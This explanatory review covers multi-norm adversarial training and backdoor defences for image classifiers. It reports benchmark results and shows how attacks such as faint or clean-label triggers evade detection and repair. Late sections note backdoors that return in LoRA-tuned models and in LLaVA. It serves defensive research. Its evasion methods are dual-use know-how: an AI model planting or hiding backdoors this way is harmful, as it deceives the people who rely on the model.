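An L∞ attacker therefore tends to add faint noise everywhere, while an L1 attacker can add a few strong specks. Spatial changes fit none of these budgets well, because shifting an image one pixel sideways hardly alters how it looks but can change thousands of colour values by large amounts.

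### How much carries over from a single norm

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained one network against L2 changes and another against L∞ changes, then ran twelve attacks on each. StAdv bends the image slightly, and ReColor shifts its colours. The snow attack uses an optimiser to choose the most harmful simulated snow, so it is harsher than random bad weather. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent.

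| Test | Trained on L2, 0.5 | Trained on L∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.08 | 85.53 |
| L2, 0.5 | 70.02 | 59.36 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 29.38 | 50.98 |
| ReColor | 33.69 | 56.27 |
| JPEG-based attack | 64.22 | 54.02 |
| Snow | 24.59 | 36.79 |
| StAdv | 0.79 | 6.34 |
| Survives all twelve attacks | 0.10 | 1.31 |

Protection carries over between norms, but unevenly. The L∞-trained network was about 11 points worse against L2 attacks than the L2-trained network, while the L2-trained network was about 22 points worse against L∞ attacks. L∞ training also helped more against colour shifts and snow, but it reduced clean accuracy more. Both networks failed almost completely against bending, which is not apparent from their averages over the twelve attacks, 44.25% and 48.66%.

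Random corruptions such as blur and sensor noise are a milder test than attacks, because nobody chooses them to fool the network. In *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025), an L∞-trained network with 84.32% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 scored 75.20% on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted copy of the test images, at the highest severity. The comparison included no normally trained network, so we can't tell how much of the 75.20% came from adversarial training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) suggests that clean accuracy matters a great deal here. Among the many L∞-trained networks it compared, those that did well on clean images also tended to do well on corrupted ones, but clean accuracy was a much poorer guide to performance under L1 attack.

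### Why one protection can weaken another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used a simple problem to show how two kinds of robustness can conflict. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features each equal the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but their sum is informative.

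Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.02. When the label is +1, their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct about 98% of the time. An L∞ attacker who can move every feature by 0.04 can lower the sum by 400, from an average of 200 to −200, but can lower the strong feature only from 1 to 0.96. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change the strong feature from 1 to −1, but can change the sum by only 2.

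A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the L∞ attacker, and one that relies on the sum resists the L1 attacker. Tramèr and Boneh proved that at these budgets no classifier can average above 50% accuracy across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They proved a similar conflict between L∞ noise and small rotations and shifts. They call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations.

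Real photographs have many more features that a classifier can use, so the proof doesn't establish that every image classifier faces this conflict. But it explains why adding robustness to one attack can remove robustness to another. Dai and colleagues observed this when they took a CIFAR-10 network trained on L2 changes and trained it further on StAdv alone. Accuracy rose from 2.08% to 54.50% under StAdv, but fell from 69.70% to 45.45% under L2 attack and from 28.41% to 6.09% under L∞ attack.

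### Training on several attacks at once

The obvious remedy is to include every attack in training. Let A₁ to Aₙ be the attacks, and let Aₖ(x) be the altered image that attack k finds. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two objectives:

average loss: min over θ of the average over images of [ (1/n) Σₖ L(θ, Aₖ(x), y) ]

worst-case loss: min over θ of the average over images of [ maxₖ L(θ, Aₖ(x), y) ]

If three attacks produce losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 3.0 on an image, the average objective is 1.2 and the worst-case objective is 3.0. Training on the average objective can leave the classifier very vulnerable to one attack as long as the others fail. The worst-case objective trains the classifier only against whichever attack currently produces the highest loss.

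Union accuracy measures robustness to a set of attacks as the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under every one of them. As *S2O* (2026) points out, it can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, and it can be far below that. A network with 70% accuracy under one attack and 50% under another has a union accuracy between 20% and 50%, depending on how many images it misclassifies under both.

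Tramèr and Boneh found that training on several attacks usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with a network trained for each attack alone. The failure was more striking on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks appeared to resist all three, but attacks that used no gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%. The network had learned to mask the gradients that the L1 and L2 attacks used in training relied on, so those attacks no longer found images it would misclassify.

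Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, traced part of the problem to running each attack separately. Their method, multi steepest descent, builds one change δ and considers every norm at every step:

1. For each norm p, take a step vₚ in the direction that raises the loss fastest under that norm.
2. Project each result back into its own budget: δₚ = Πₚ(δ + vₚ).
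3. Keep whichever δₚ gives the highest loss, and start the next step from there.

The search can begin with faint noise and switch to a few strong changes, which a separate L∞ or L1 attack would not do. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, accuracy against the union of the three attacks reached 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for the simpler combinations. On MNIST, it rose from 42.1% to 58.4%.

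Adding spatial and colour attacks makes the task harder. Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on L2, L∞, StAdv (spatial) and ReColor (colour) attacks together, minimising either the average or the worst-case loss. Average accuracy under attack was almost the same, at 54.50% for average loss and 54.18% for worst-case loss, but union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all four attacks, was 30.39% for the first and 37.44% for the second. An attacker free to choose among the four could therefore still fool the better network on most images. That network had 84.30% clean accuracy, while a network trained on L2 alone had 91.17% but a union accuracy of only 1.24%.

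More recent training methods have reduced the conflict between norms. Wang, Mo and colleagues' Generalist++ trains a separate copy of the network for each task and periodically averages their parameters. With one copy for L∞ and one for L2, the combined CIFAR-10 network had 46.24% accuracy under L∞ attack and 65.09% under L2 attack. Ordinary L∞ training gave 44.37% and 56.99%, with slightly lower clean accuracy. Generalist++ improved L2 robustness without reducing L∞ robustness, so the extra error that Tramèr and Boneh measured isn't inevitable for these two norms.

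Reported union figures need careful reading, however. Wang, Mo and colleagues give this network a "union" score of 55.67%, but they define it as the average of the two accuracies. Its union accuracy in the usual sense can't be above 46.24%. The choice of budgets can also make one attack redundant. *S2O* reports record union accuracy for budgets of 2/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, but on a CIFAR-10 image, every change within that L∞ budget has an L2 length of at most 0.43, so the L2 budget already covers it. The second set of budgets in *S2O*, with 8/255 in L∞ and 1.5 in L2, avoids this.

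Even a high union accuracy shows robustness only to attackers who use one attack at a time. Tramèr and Boneh also considered an attacker who combines attacks on the same image and uses, for example, half the noise budget and half the rotation budget. For a linear classifier, they proved that mixing two norms gives the attacker no advantage over choosing the better one, but that mixing L∞ noise with rotations and shifts can give an advantage. Their neural networks behaved in the same way.

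### Choosing which attack to train on

Running every attack on every image is slow. In the four-attack experiment, Dai and colleagues needed 61 hours to train with the worst-case objective but only 13 when they picked one attack at random for each batch of images. Random choice gave a union accuracy of 30.76%, about the same as the average objective.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, choose the attack more deliberately. A bandit problem is that of a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to divide a limited number of plays between testing the machines and using the best one so far. Here each machine is an attack. Its reward R combines how quickly the loss under that attack has been falling with how training on it seems to affect the others. The chance of selecting an attack grows with:

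exp(αR) + √(2 ln N / n)

N is the total number of selections so far, n is the number of times this attack was selected, and α sets how much the reward counts. The square root is large for an attack that the method has rarely selected, so the method keeps returning to it.

One study took a CIFAR-10 network already trained on L∞ perturbations and trained it for ten more rounds on 21 attacks. Three were norm-based, and the other 18 included fog, blur and a whirlpool distortion. Average accuracy under attack rose from 33.51% to 51.79%, and clean accuracy rose from 82.90% to 85.26%. Running all 21 attacks at every step took about twenty times as long and gave an average accuracy under attack of 51.46%.

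The bandit contributed little of this improvement on CIFAR-10. Choosing attacks at random achieved 51.41%, which differs from the bandit's result by about as much as results vary between runs. The gap was wider on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, where the bandit achieved 57.76% and random choice 55.91%. Most of the benefit evidently came from including many attacks.

These results also concern attacks that the network was trained on. When Wang, Wei and colleagues added the attacks to training in groups, accuracy on some groups rose clearly once they were included, which suggests that training on the earlier groups had not been a full substitute. Accuracy against attacks in the three norms fell slightly as more groups were added. Training on norm-bounded changes improved robustness to most of the other attacks, but training on most of the others reduced robustness to norm-bounded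 changes.

### Preparing for attacks nobody has listed

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to do without a list of attacks. Their idea was that most useful adversarial examples have something in common, namely that they look like the original to a person. They approximate this likeness by comparing how a neural network responds to the two images:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

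φ(x) denotes the network's internal responses to an image x. Perceptual adversarial training uses the worst image it can find within a fixed distance d of x, whether that image differs from x in noise, colour or shape.

Wang, Wei and colleagues compared perceptual training with their own bandit method on MultiRobustBench, which combines results over several attacks and strengths into one score. With the same type of network, perceptual training scored slightly higher (58.49 against 57.17) without needing a list of attacks, but it used almost five times as much computation. Its clean accuracy was only 71.58%, far below that of the CIFAR-10 networks trained on a single norm. Dai and colleagues conclude that defences designed for unforeseen attacks still don't achieve high robustness across attacks.

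One approach adds a penalty to ordinary adversarial training. If h(x) is the list of class scores for an image x, the penalty is the largest distance ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ between the scores for x and any allowed altered version x′, averaged over the training images. The gap between a network's losses under two attacks is provably limited by how far each attack can move these scores, plus a term that shrinks as the number of images grows. This is a reason to keep the scores steady, but it doesn't guarantee protection against an unknown attack, because training controls the distance only for the attack it uses.

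In practice the penalty sometimes helped considerably. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of a network trained only on L2 changes from 2.08% to 48.23% under StAdv, and from 44.94% to 65.46% under ReColor. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points. Dai and colleagues tested StAdv with 20 steps of optimisation and the norms with the full AutoAttack suite, so the StAdv figure comes from a less demanding test. In the experiment with twelve attacks, a network trained with half the penalty had 17.44% accuracy under StAdv and classified only 5.94% of images correctly under all twelve. The best result for any penalty they listed in that comparison was 8.36%.

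Protection against other perturbations also depends on the network and its pretraining. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on each of six small image datasets, training only against L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. It measured accuracy on clean images, under L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, and on common corruptions. The best configuration averaged 66% across all 30 pairings of dataset and test, and the worst averaged 9%. On two datasets, Caltech101 and a set of satellite images, the best networks exceeded 80% on every test.

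The overall winner was ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, which means that it applies the same small filters across the whole image. It had learned from a very large set of labelled photographs and used TRADES, a loss that rewards correct answers on clean images and penalises any difference between the answers to an image and its altered copy:

L(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

KL divergence measures how much the two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The same ConvNeXt averaged 53% with ordinary adversarial training. Adversarial pretraining helped most when there was little time to adapt the network. After full adaptation with TRADES, a ConvNeXt with adversarial pretraining and one with normal pretraining on the same photographs both averaged 55%.

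The 66% average depends partly on the chosen budgets. On the 224 by 224 pixel images used, an L∞ budget of 4/255 allows an L2 length of about 6.1, but the L2 attacks in the test had a budget of only 2. The average also includes clean images and the L∞ attack used in training. The results are good evidence that L∞ training can carry over to other norms and to corruptions when the pretrained network is well chosen, but the tests included no spatial attacks like StAdv, which did the most damage elsewhere.

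### Stronger and weaker versions of the same attack

Training at one perturbation budget doesn't carry over perfectly to another, even under the same norm. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained networks at different L∞ budgets and tested each with 20-step PGD. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network.

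| Training budget | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.09 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |
| Random budget for training | 87.59 | 78.58 | 67.01 | 39.21 |
| Hou and Liu's network | 93.85 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 |

Training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. It still protected well against smaller changes, because a larger L∞ budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. Training at 2/255 gave much weaker protection against larger changes, and that network lost more than half its accuracy as the attack budget rose from 4/255 to 8/255. Varying the budget during training gave a compromise.

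Hou and Liu's network takes the expected budget ε as a second input. A small added network turns ε into a scale Γ(ε) and an offset B(ε), which adjust the main network's internal features F(x):

(1 + Γ(ε)) ⊙ F(x) + B(ε)

A single network can then behave like several specialised ones, with only 4.6% more parameters. On CIFAR-10, it matched or beat the specialised networks in the table. A larger version did much worse on Tiny-ImageNet, where its accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 was 21.82%, compared with 39.61% for a network trained at that budget.

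The network reaches its high clean accuracy and its high robust accuracy at different settings of ε, so the user has to supply a value without knowing what an attacker will do. Hou and Liu report that the network tolerates a mismatch between this value and the attacker's real budget. The defence also depends on the attacker staying within L∞, since ε does not measure how much an image has been bent or recoloured.

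## Do backdoor defences work on triggers they were not built for?

Adversarial training protects against a stated set of changes, so its limits are fairly easy to find. Designers of backdoor defences usually don't know what the trigger looks like, so they have to assume something about triggers in general. An attacker who knows the assumption can look for a trigger that violates it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) observed that each defence targets a specific class of attacks and usually works well under only one threat model.

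The choice of defence also depends on what the defender has access to. A company that trains its own network can inspect the training images and change how training works. Someone who downloads a finished network may have only the network and a few clean images. Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers and found that nearly 60% of the defences worked on finished networks and 33% worked during training.

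### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) needs only a trained network and some correctly labelled images. It is based on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class. Getting a network to classify an arbitrary picture as a "bird" normally takes a large change to the picture, but if "bird" is the backdoor's target, a change the size of the trigger is enough.

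The method therefore looks for the smallest patch that sends every image to a given class t. It searches over the patch's mask m and pattern Δ:

minimise over m and Δ: average of L( f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ), t ) + λ‖m‖₁

The first term rewards patches that produce class t, and the second penalises large ones. After repeating the search for every class, the defender checks whether one patch is unusually small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the usual test, which compares each patch with the median:

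anomaly index = |patch size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median size)

Suppose the median patch covers 60 pixels and the median distance from that size is 10 pixels. A class with a 12-pixel patch has an index of 48 / 14.8, or about 3.2. An index above 2 counts as a likely backdoor.

This works if the trigger is small, replaces pixels, and has the same effect on any image. Most classes must also be free of backdoors, or the target class won't stand out. Wang, Yao and colleagues stated this assumption and argued that an attacker would not risk detection by planting many backdoors in one network. They also adapted their search to find triggers that work only on certain classes of image.

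Attackers have since violated each assumption. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) used faint triggers with adjustable opacity. The target class's anomaly index stayed below the threshold of 2 on all six datasets, ranging from 0.09 on CIFAR-10 to 1.76 on a set of flower photographs. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the highest index was 0.81 for a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor to one class, 1.65 for a network with backdoors to several classes, and 1.32 for a clean network. A threshold low enough to catch the network with one target would also have flagged the clean one.

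Some triggers have no fixed patch for a defence to reconstruct. WaNet moves the image's existing pixels. The Input-Aware attack, as Abbasi and colleagues describe it, trains a generator that makes a different trigger for each image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that methods that reconstruct a fixed patch also miss triggers such as a change in the image's overall style.

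Neural Cleanse isn't fully reliable even on patches. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), its search can get stuck and miss a patch of the type it was designed to find. It can also find a patch that works almost perfectly for a class that was not poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one reconstructed trigger looked like an actual aeroplane, so the network classified it as "airplane". Networks without a backdoor have such weaknesses too, so a small reconstructed patch does not prove an attack.

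### Looking for outliers among the training images

A defender who has the training data can try to find the poisoned images and delete them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, did this using the network's internal representations of the images. Since the trigger alone predicts the attacker's label, training should amplify the trigger's signal in these representations, and poisoned images should end up far from clean images of the same class.

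The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record a feature vector R(x) for every image x in a class.
2. Subtract the class average R̄ and find the direction v along which the vectors vary most.
3. Give each image the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
4. Delete the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

The defender sets an upper limit on how many poisoned images to expect, and the method deletes one and a half times that number from each class. Tran and colleagues proved that it can separate the two groups if their averages are far enough apart:

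‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the images are poisoned, and about 24σ apart when 1% are. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work when the groups are closer.

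On CIFAR-10, 250 mislabelled images among the 5,000 of a class were enough to make the network misclassify about 90% of triggered test images. Deleting the outliers and retraining brought that rate to within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation failed on raw pixels, which supports the idea that training amplifies the trigger. But the triggers were all small marks (a single pixel, an X or an L), and every poisoned image was taken from another class and mislabelled.

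When an attack keeps the correct labels and hides the trigger during training, the separation between poisoned and clean images can disappear. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested Spectral Signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. Although the defence was set to flag 135 images and was given the class to examine, it found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes and about half of them at best.

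Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, went further and designed mislabelled poison that does not separate from clean images in feature space. Suppose an attacker adds a weak trigger to 200 images from various classes, relabels 100 of them as "bird", and keeps the correct labels on the other 100. A network that classified every image with the trigger as "bird" would get the correctly labelled group wrong. To fit both groups, it has to combine the trigger with the ordinary content of the image, so the poisoned images stay closer to the clean ones.

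The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor, so Qi and colleagues use the full-strength trigger at test time. During training, they put different pieces of the trigger on different images, which scatters the images and makes it harder for the defender to find a cluster. The attacker only needs to supply a small part of the training data, whereas earlier attacks that suppressed the separation required control of the whole training process.

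Before building these attacks, Qi and colleagues confirmed that poisoned and clean images separate under a wide range of existing attacks. Defenders had generalised correctly from the attacks they knew, but new attacks did not have to resemble those. Later defences are designed to measure the separation in ways that are harder to evade. In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue that an adaptive attacker can easily defeat clustering and simple distances, and they propose a measure intended to withstand such attacks.

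### Catching what the network learns too quickly

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) identifies poisoned images by how quickly the model learns them, rather than by their position in feature space. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss. For every attack, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of them, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data.

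Simply deleting the images with the lowest loss after a few passes doesn't work well. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 of them. ABL therefore widens the gap first. In the early phase it trains on the following loss for each image, with γ set to 0.5:

sign(L − γ) · L

While an image's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once the loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Clean images tend to hover around the threshold, but poisoned images are so easy to learn that their loss falls through it. ABL then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss, and in the later phase minimises:

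average loss on the remaining images − average loss on the isolated images

The minus sign makes the network unlearn the isolated images. A small sample is enough because all the poisoned images share the same link between trigger and target class. Li and colleagues found that isolating 1% of the data could break the backdoor even when half the dataset was poisoned. Across ten attacks, they reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to about the level of random guessing, and the networks were almost as accurate on clean images as networks trained on clean data. They left out data augmentation, such as flipping and cropping, because it interferes with some backdoors.

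Li and colleagues argue that their defence should generalise because attackers can't easily avoid triggers that the network learns quickly. A trigger learned slowly would be less effective or require more poisoned images. This argument is better than those for most defences, but it assumes that the trigger is equally strong in training and at test time. Qi and colleagues' attack violates that assumption by using a weak trigger in training and a strong one at test time. Two of the nine attacks that Li and colleagues examined also slowed the fall in loss somewhat.

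ABL also relies on the backdoor having one target class. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger might make the network label cats as dogs and dogs as frogs. The network then has to recognise the animal as well as the trigger, so the poisoned images may be no easier to learn than clean ones. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists two later methods that refine the isolation step. One adjusts the split between clean and suspect data during training, and the other isolates images gradually to reduce false alarms.

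### Repairing a finished network

A defender without access to the training data can try to remove a backdoor by retraining the network on a small set of trusted images. Ordinary fine-tuning continues training on these images, which don't contain the trigger, in the hope that the network will stop responding to it. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) first fine-tunes a copy of the network as a teacher, then trains the original network to match the teacher's attention maps, which record where in the image each layer responds most strongly. If the teacher has become less sensitive to the trigger, the repaired network should be too.

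Fine-tuning may not weaken every trigger enough for this to work. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, repaired networks using 5% of the training data as trusted images, and counted a repair as successful if the ASR was 10% or lower. NAD succeeded against BadNets patches on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the traffic signs of GTSRB. It succeeded against WaNet in only one of three attempts on CIFAR-100 and on GTSRB. It never succeeded against Input-Aware triggers on the three datasets with the main network designs, although it did with VGG19 on CIFAR-100. Plain fine-tuning failed in the same way.

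*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that clean images don't contain the trigger. The attacker searches the training set for a pattern that many images already have, such as a particular combination of frequencies, and relabels some of those images without changing their pixels. At test time, the attacker adds the pattern to other images. Because clean images also contain the pattern, distillation on them can transfer the backdoor. The attack success rate stayed above 96% after standard distillation with clean data.

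Realistic objects can cause trouble as well. A, Samavedam and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense*, report that early defences, including NAD and Neural Cleanse, worked only on simple patches, and that existing repair methods did poorly when they adapted them to triggers such as sunglasses, tattoos and face masks. Their own method computes the average feature vector of each class and, during fine-tuning, penalises movement from the correct class towards the target class:

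L = classification loss + λ · cos(∇L_p, P_t − P_c)

L_p is the squared distance between an image's features and P_c, the average features of its correct class. P_t is the same average for the target class. The penalty does not depend on the trigger's appearance, which is probably why the method worked on patches, blended images, warps and objects. The basic version needs to know the target class and finds it with Neural Cleanse, so a trigger too faint for Neural Cleanse to identify the target could also misdirect the repair. A second version does not depend on Neural Cleanse and performed about as well.

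### Sixteen defences on the same attacks

Designers test their defences with different attacks, datasets and settings, so their results are hard to compare. A typical paper in Abad and colleagues' survey used three datasets, one to three types of network, and one to five attacks. Only about 58% of the defences were tested against an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). The newest of the five most common attacks dated from 2021. Fewer than half of the papers reported clean accuracy.

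They then ran more than 3,000 experiments on 16 defences, using over 170 days of computing time. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks were three convolutional designs (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which divides an image into patches and compares them with one another. The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, whose trigger is an adversarial perturbation that works on many images. The poisoned share of the training data was usually 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20%.

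The table shows results for some of the defences with 1% poisoning, averaged over networks and attacks, in per cent.

| Defence | How it works | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy / ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | Distils from a fine-tuned copy | 64.5 / 33.2 | 0.1 / 50.0 |
| PDB | Trains in a backdoor of the defender's own to override the attacker's | 64.8 / 36.7 | No result |
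| Trap and Replace | Confines the backdoor to one part of the network and replaces that part | 55.2 / 18.1 | 14.6 / 2.9 |
| MetaSift | Sifts out a clean subset of the training data | 12.3 / 22.7 | 70.8 / 0.2 |
| Spectral Signatures | Deletes outliers in feature space | 57.9 / 63.5 | 16.0 / 84.6 |
| BadExpert | Detects triggered images at test time | 82.1 / 73.9 | 76.8 / 57.3 |

On CIFAR-100, how well the defences worked depended heavily on the type of trigger. NAD and PDB cut the ASR of patches and similar added patterns to 1% or less, while keeping clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Their average ASRs in the table are much higher because they failed to stop other triggers. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, evaded many of the defences. Trap and Replace had the most usable trade-off against it, with an ASR of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%. MetaSift also lowered the ASR, but clean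 accuracy fell below 10%.

A defence that works against a difficult trigger may still fail against an easy one. BadNets still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.8% on CIFAR-100 after Incompatibility Clustering, which tries to separate poisoned from clean data before training. Results also depended on the network design. Trap and Replace held the ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121, but only to about 51% on the vision transformer.

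Nearly every defence failed on ImageNet-1K. NAD's clean accuracy was 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes, so its ASR doesn't indicate whether it removed the backdoor. ABL's accuracy was 69.7% without poisoning, but 0.2% or less at every level of poisoning. PDB didn't finish in a reasonable time. BadExpert kept the network accurate but failed to stop most attacks.

On ImageNet-1K, only MetaSift combined high clean accuracy, about 71%, with an attack success rate (ASR) close to zero. This result covers only BadNets, Blended and WaNet. Narcissus and AdvDoor had an ASR below 2% even without a defence, so they were no test of MetaSift. Its success did not carry over to the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset, where its clean accuracy was around 12%.

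A defence's assumptions explain some of its failures. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. If an attacker poisons 1% of the whole dataset and labels all those images as the target class, that class contains as many poisoned images as clean ones. At 20%, the poisoned images outnumber the clean ones twenty to one. Spectral Signatures is designed to find a poisoned minority within a class, so it would be expected to do worse as poisoning increases. The ASR after this defence rose from 41.4% at the lowest level of poisoning to 95.3% at the highest, although the attack itself also becomes stronger with more poison.

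Abad and colleagues also tested methods that only detect backdoors, including Neural Cleanse, on ten poisoned networks in each setting. These methods detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks on several network designs but missed successful Narcissus attacks.

To measure how consistent a defence is across datasets, Abad and colleagues introduced the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For each combination of settings, it takes the ASR on every dataset D and averages the distances from their mean:

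MADS = average over experiments of [ (1/|D|) Σᵢ |ASRᵢ − mean ASR| ]

If the attack success rate is 5% on one dataset, 10% on another and 60% on a third, the mean is 25% and the distances from it are 20, 15 and 35 points. The score is the average of those distances, about 23. A lower score means a more consistent defence, and most of the defences varied considerably.

However, a defence can be consistent without being effective. One that let every attack succeed on every dataset would have a perfect score of zero. Trap and Replace, PDB and I-BAU, which unlearns trigger-like perturbations, had the best scores. But on ImageNet-1K, PDB produced no result, and clean accuracy was about 2% for I-BAU and about 15% for Trap and Replace. The score is useful only for comparing defences that keep the network working.

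Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and acknowledge that this "may (and probably did)" understate what several of them can do. Default settings are a fairer test of ASR than of clean accuracy. Anyone using NAD on ImageNet-1K would notice that the network had stopped working and could adjust the settings using clean images alone. A high ASR is harder to correct, because a defender who doesn't have the trigger can't measure it.

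When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. The comparison may overstate how well the defences work, because none of the five attacks was designed to defeat a particular defence. Abad and colleagues recommend testing against triggers that are hard to detect in different places. For example, WaNet is hard to see in the image but not in feature space, while the blended version of Qi and colleagues' attack is hard to detect in feature space but not in the image.

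### Whether repaired networks stay repaired

Even a low attack success rate (ASR) after repair doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone, since the test only tries the original trigger on the network in its current state. Song and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which backdoors returned after repair. Min and colleagues found that repaired networks could quickly regain their backdoor, and Zhu and colleagues found that backdoors could lie dormant until an attacker reactivated them.

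An attacker can reactivate a backdoor by adjusting the trigger. They send triggered images to the repaired network, read the probabilities it returns, and search for small extra changes that bring back the target class. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tested this attack on traffic signs against three repair methods. Its own method, IMS, kept the attack success rate below 50% in only half of the scenarios. Another method, SAU, resisted somewhat better, but when the attack failed, SAU did not restore the correct label much more often than the others.

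These results are evidence that part of the backdoor survived only if the attack works better on a repaired network than on one that never had a backdoor. A small change computed to make a network assign one image to a chosen class is also an adversarial example, and would often fool a clean network too.

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) makes that comparison for a different threat model, in which the attacker can slip a few poisoned examples into later training. The experiments are on LoRA adapters, small sets of added parameters used to fine-tune large models. Repair reduced the ASR to zero, but one pass through five poisoned examples brought it back to 100%. A model that had never had the backdoor still had an ASR of zero after the same training. The repair had evidently left something behind that made the backdoor much easier to relearn.

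*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that two pruning methods also failed to prevent this in LLaVA-1.5, a model that generates text about images. The attack success rate was high again after as few as 50 poisoned samples. It rose much more slowly with the paper's own method, OrthoPurify, which removes the directions in the model's parameters that it links to the backdoor. Neither experiment used an image classifier, so the number of samples may not apply to classifiers, but the test would be easy to run on one.

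### Losses that average accuracy hides

Clean accuracy after repair can also be misleading, because it averages over all classes. Suppose one class in a hundred loses 50 points and the rest stay the same. Overall accuracy falls by only half a point, and small gains elsewhere can hide even that. Song and colleagues therefore measured the loss for each class c separately:

D_c = max(0, accuracy on c before repair − accuracy on c after repair)

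They tested six repair methods against BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware triggers. For each method, they chose the version with the best overall accuracy among those that reduced the attack success rate to 10% or less. Only then did they look at individual classes. The table shows some of the results, with changes in percentage points.

| Dataset and attack | Repair method | ASR after repair | Change in overall accuracy | Largest loss in one class |
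|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 25.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | Fine-Pruning | 8.35% | +5.17 | 9.67 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | I-BAU | 0.01% | −1.01 | 29.44 |
| GTSRB, Input-Aware | I-BAU | 0.85% | +0.69 | 25.19 |

ANP removes neurons that react strongly to small disturbances, and D3 moves the parameters away from their backdoored starting point. All five repairs look successful by the usual measures, but a traffic-sign network repaired with I-BAU could have become much worse at recognising one sign while its overall accuracy improved.

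CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by a full percentage point, and the largest of the hundred per-class changes will look substantial partly by chance. The loss of about 10 points with Fine-Pruning is therefore weak evidence. A loss of 52 points is far too large to be due to chance, and D3's worst loss stayed between 24 and 26 points in three separate repairs.

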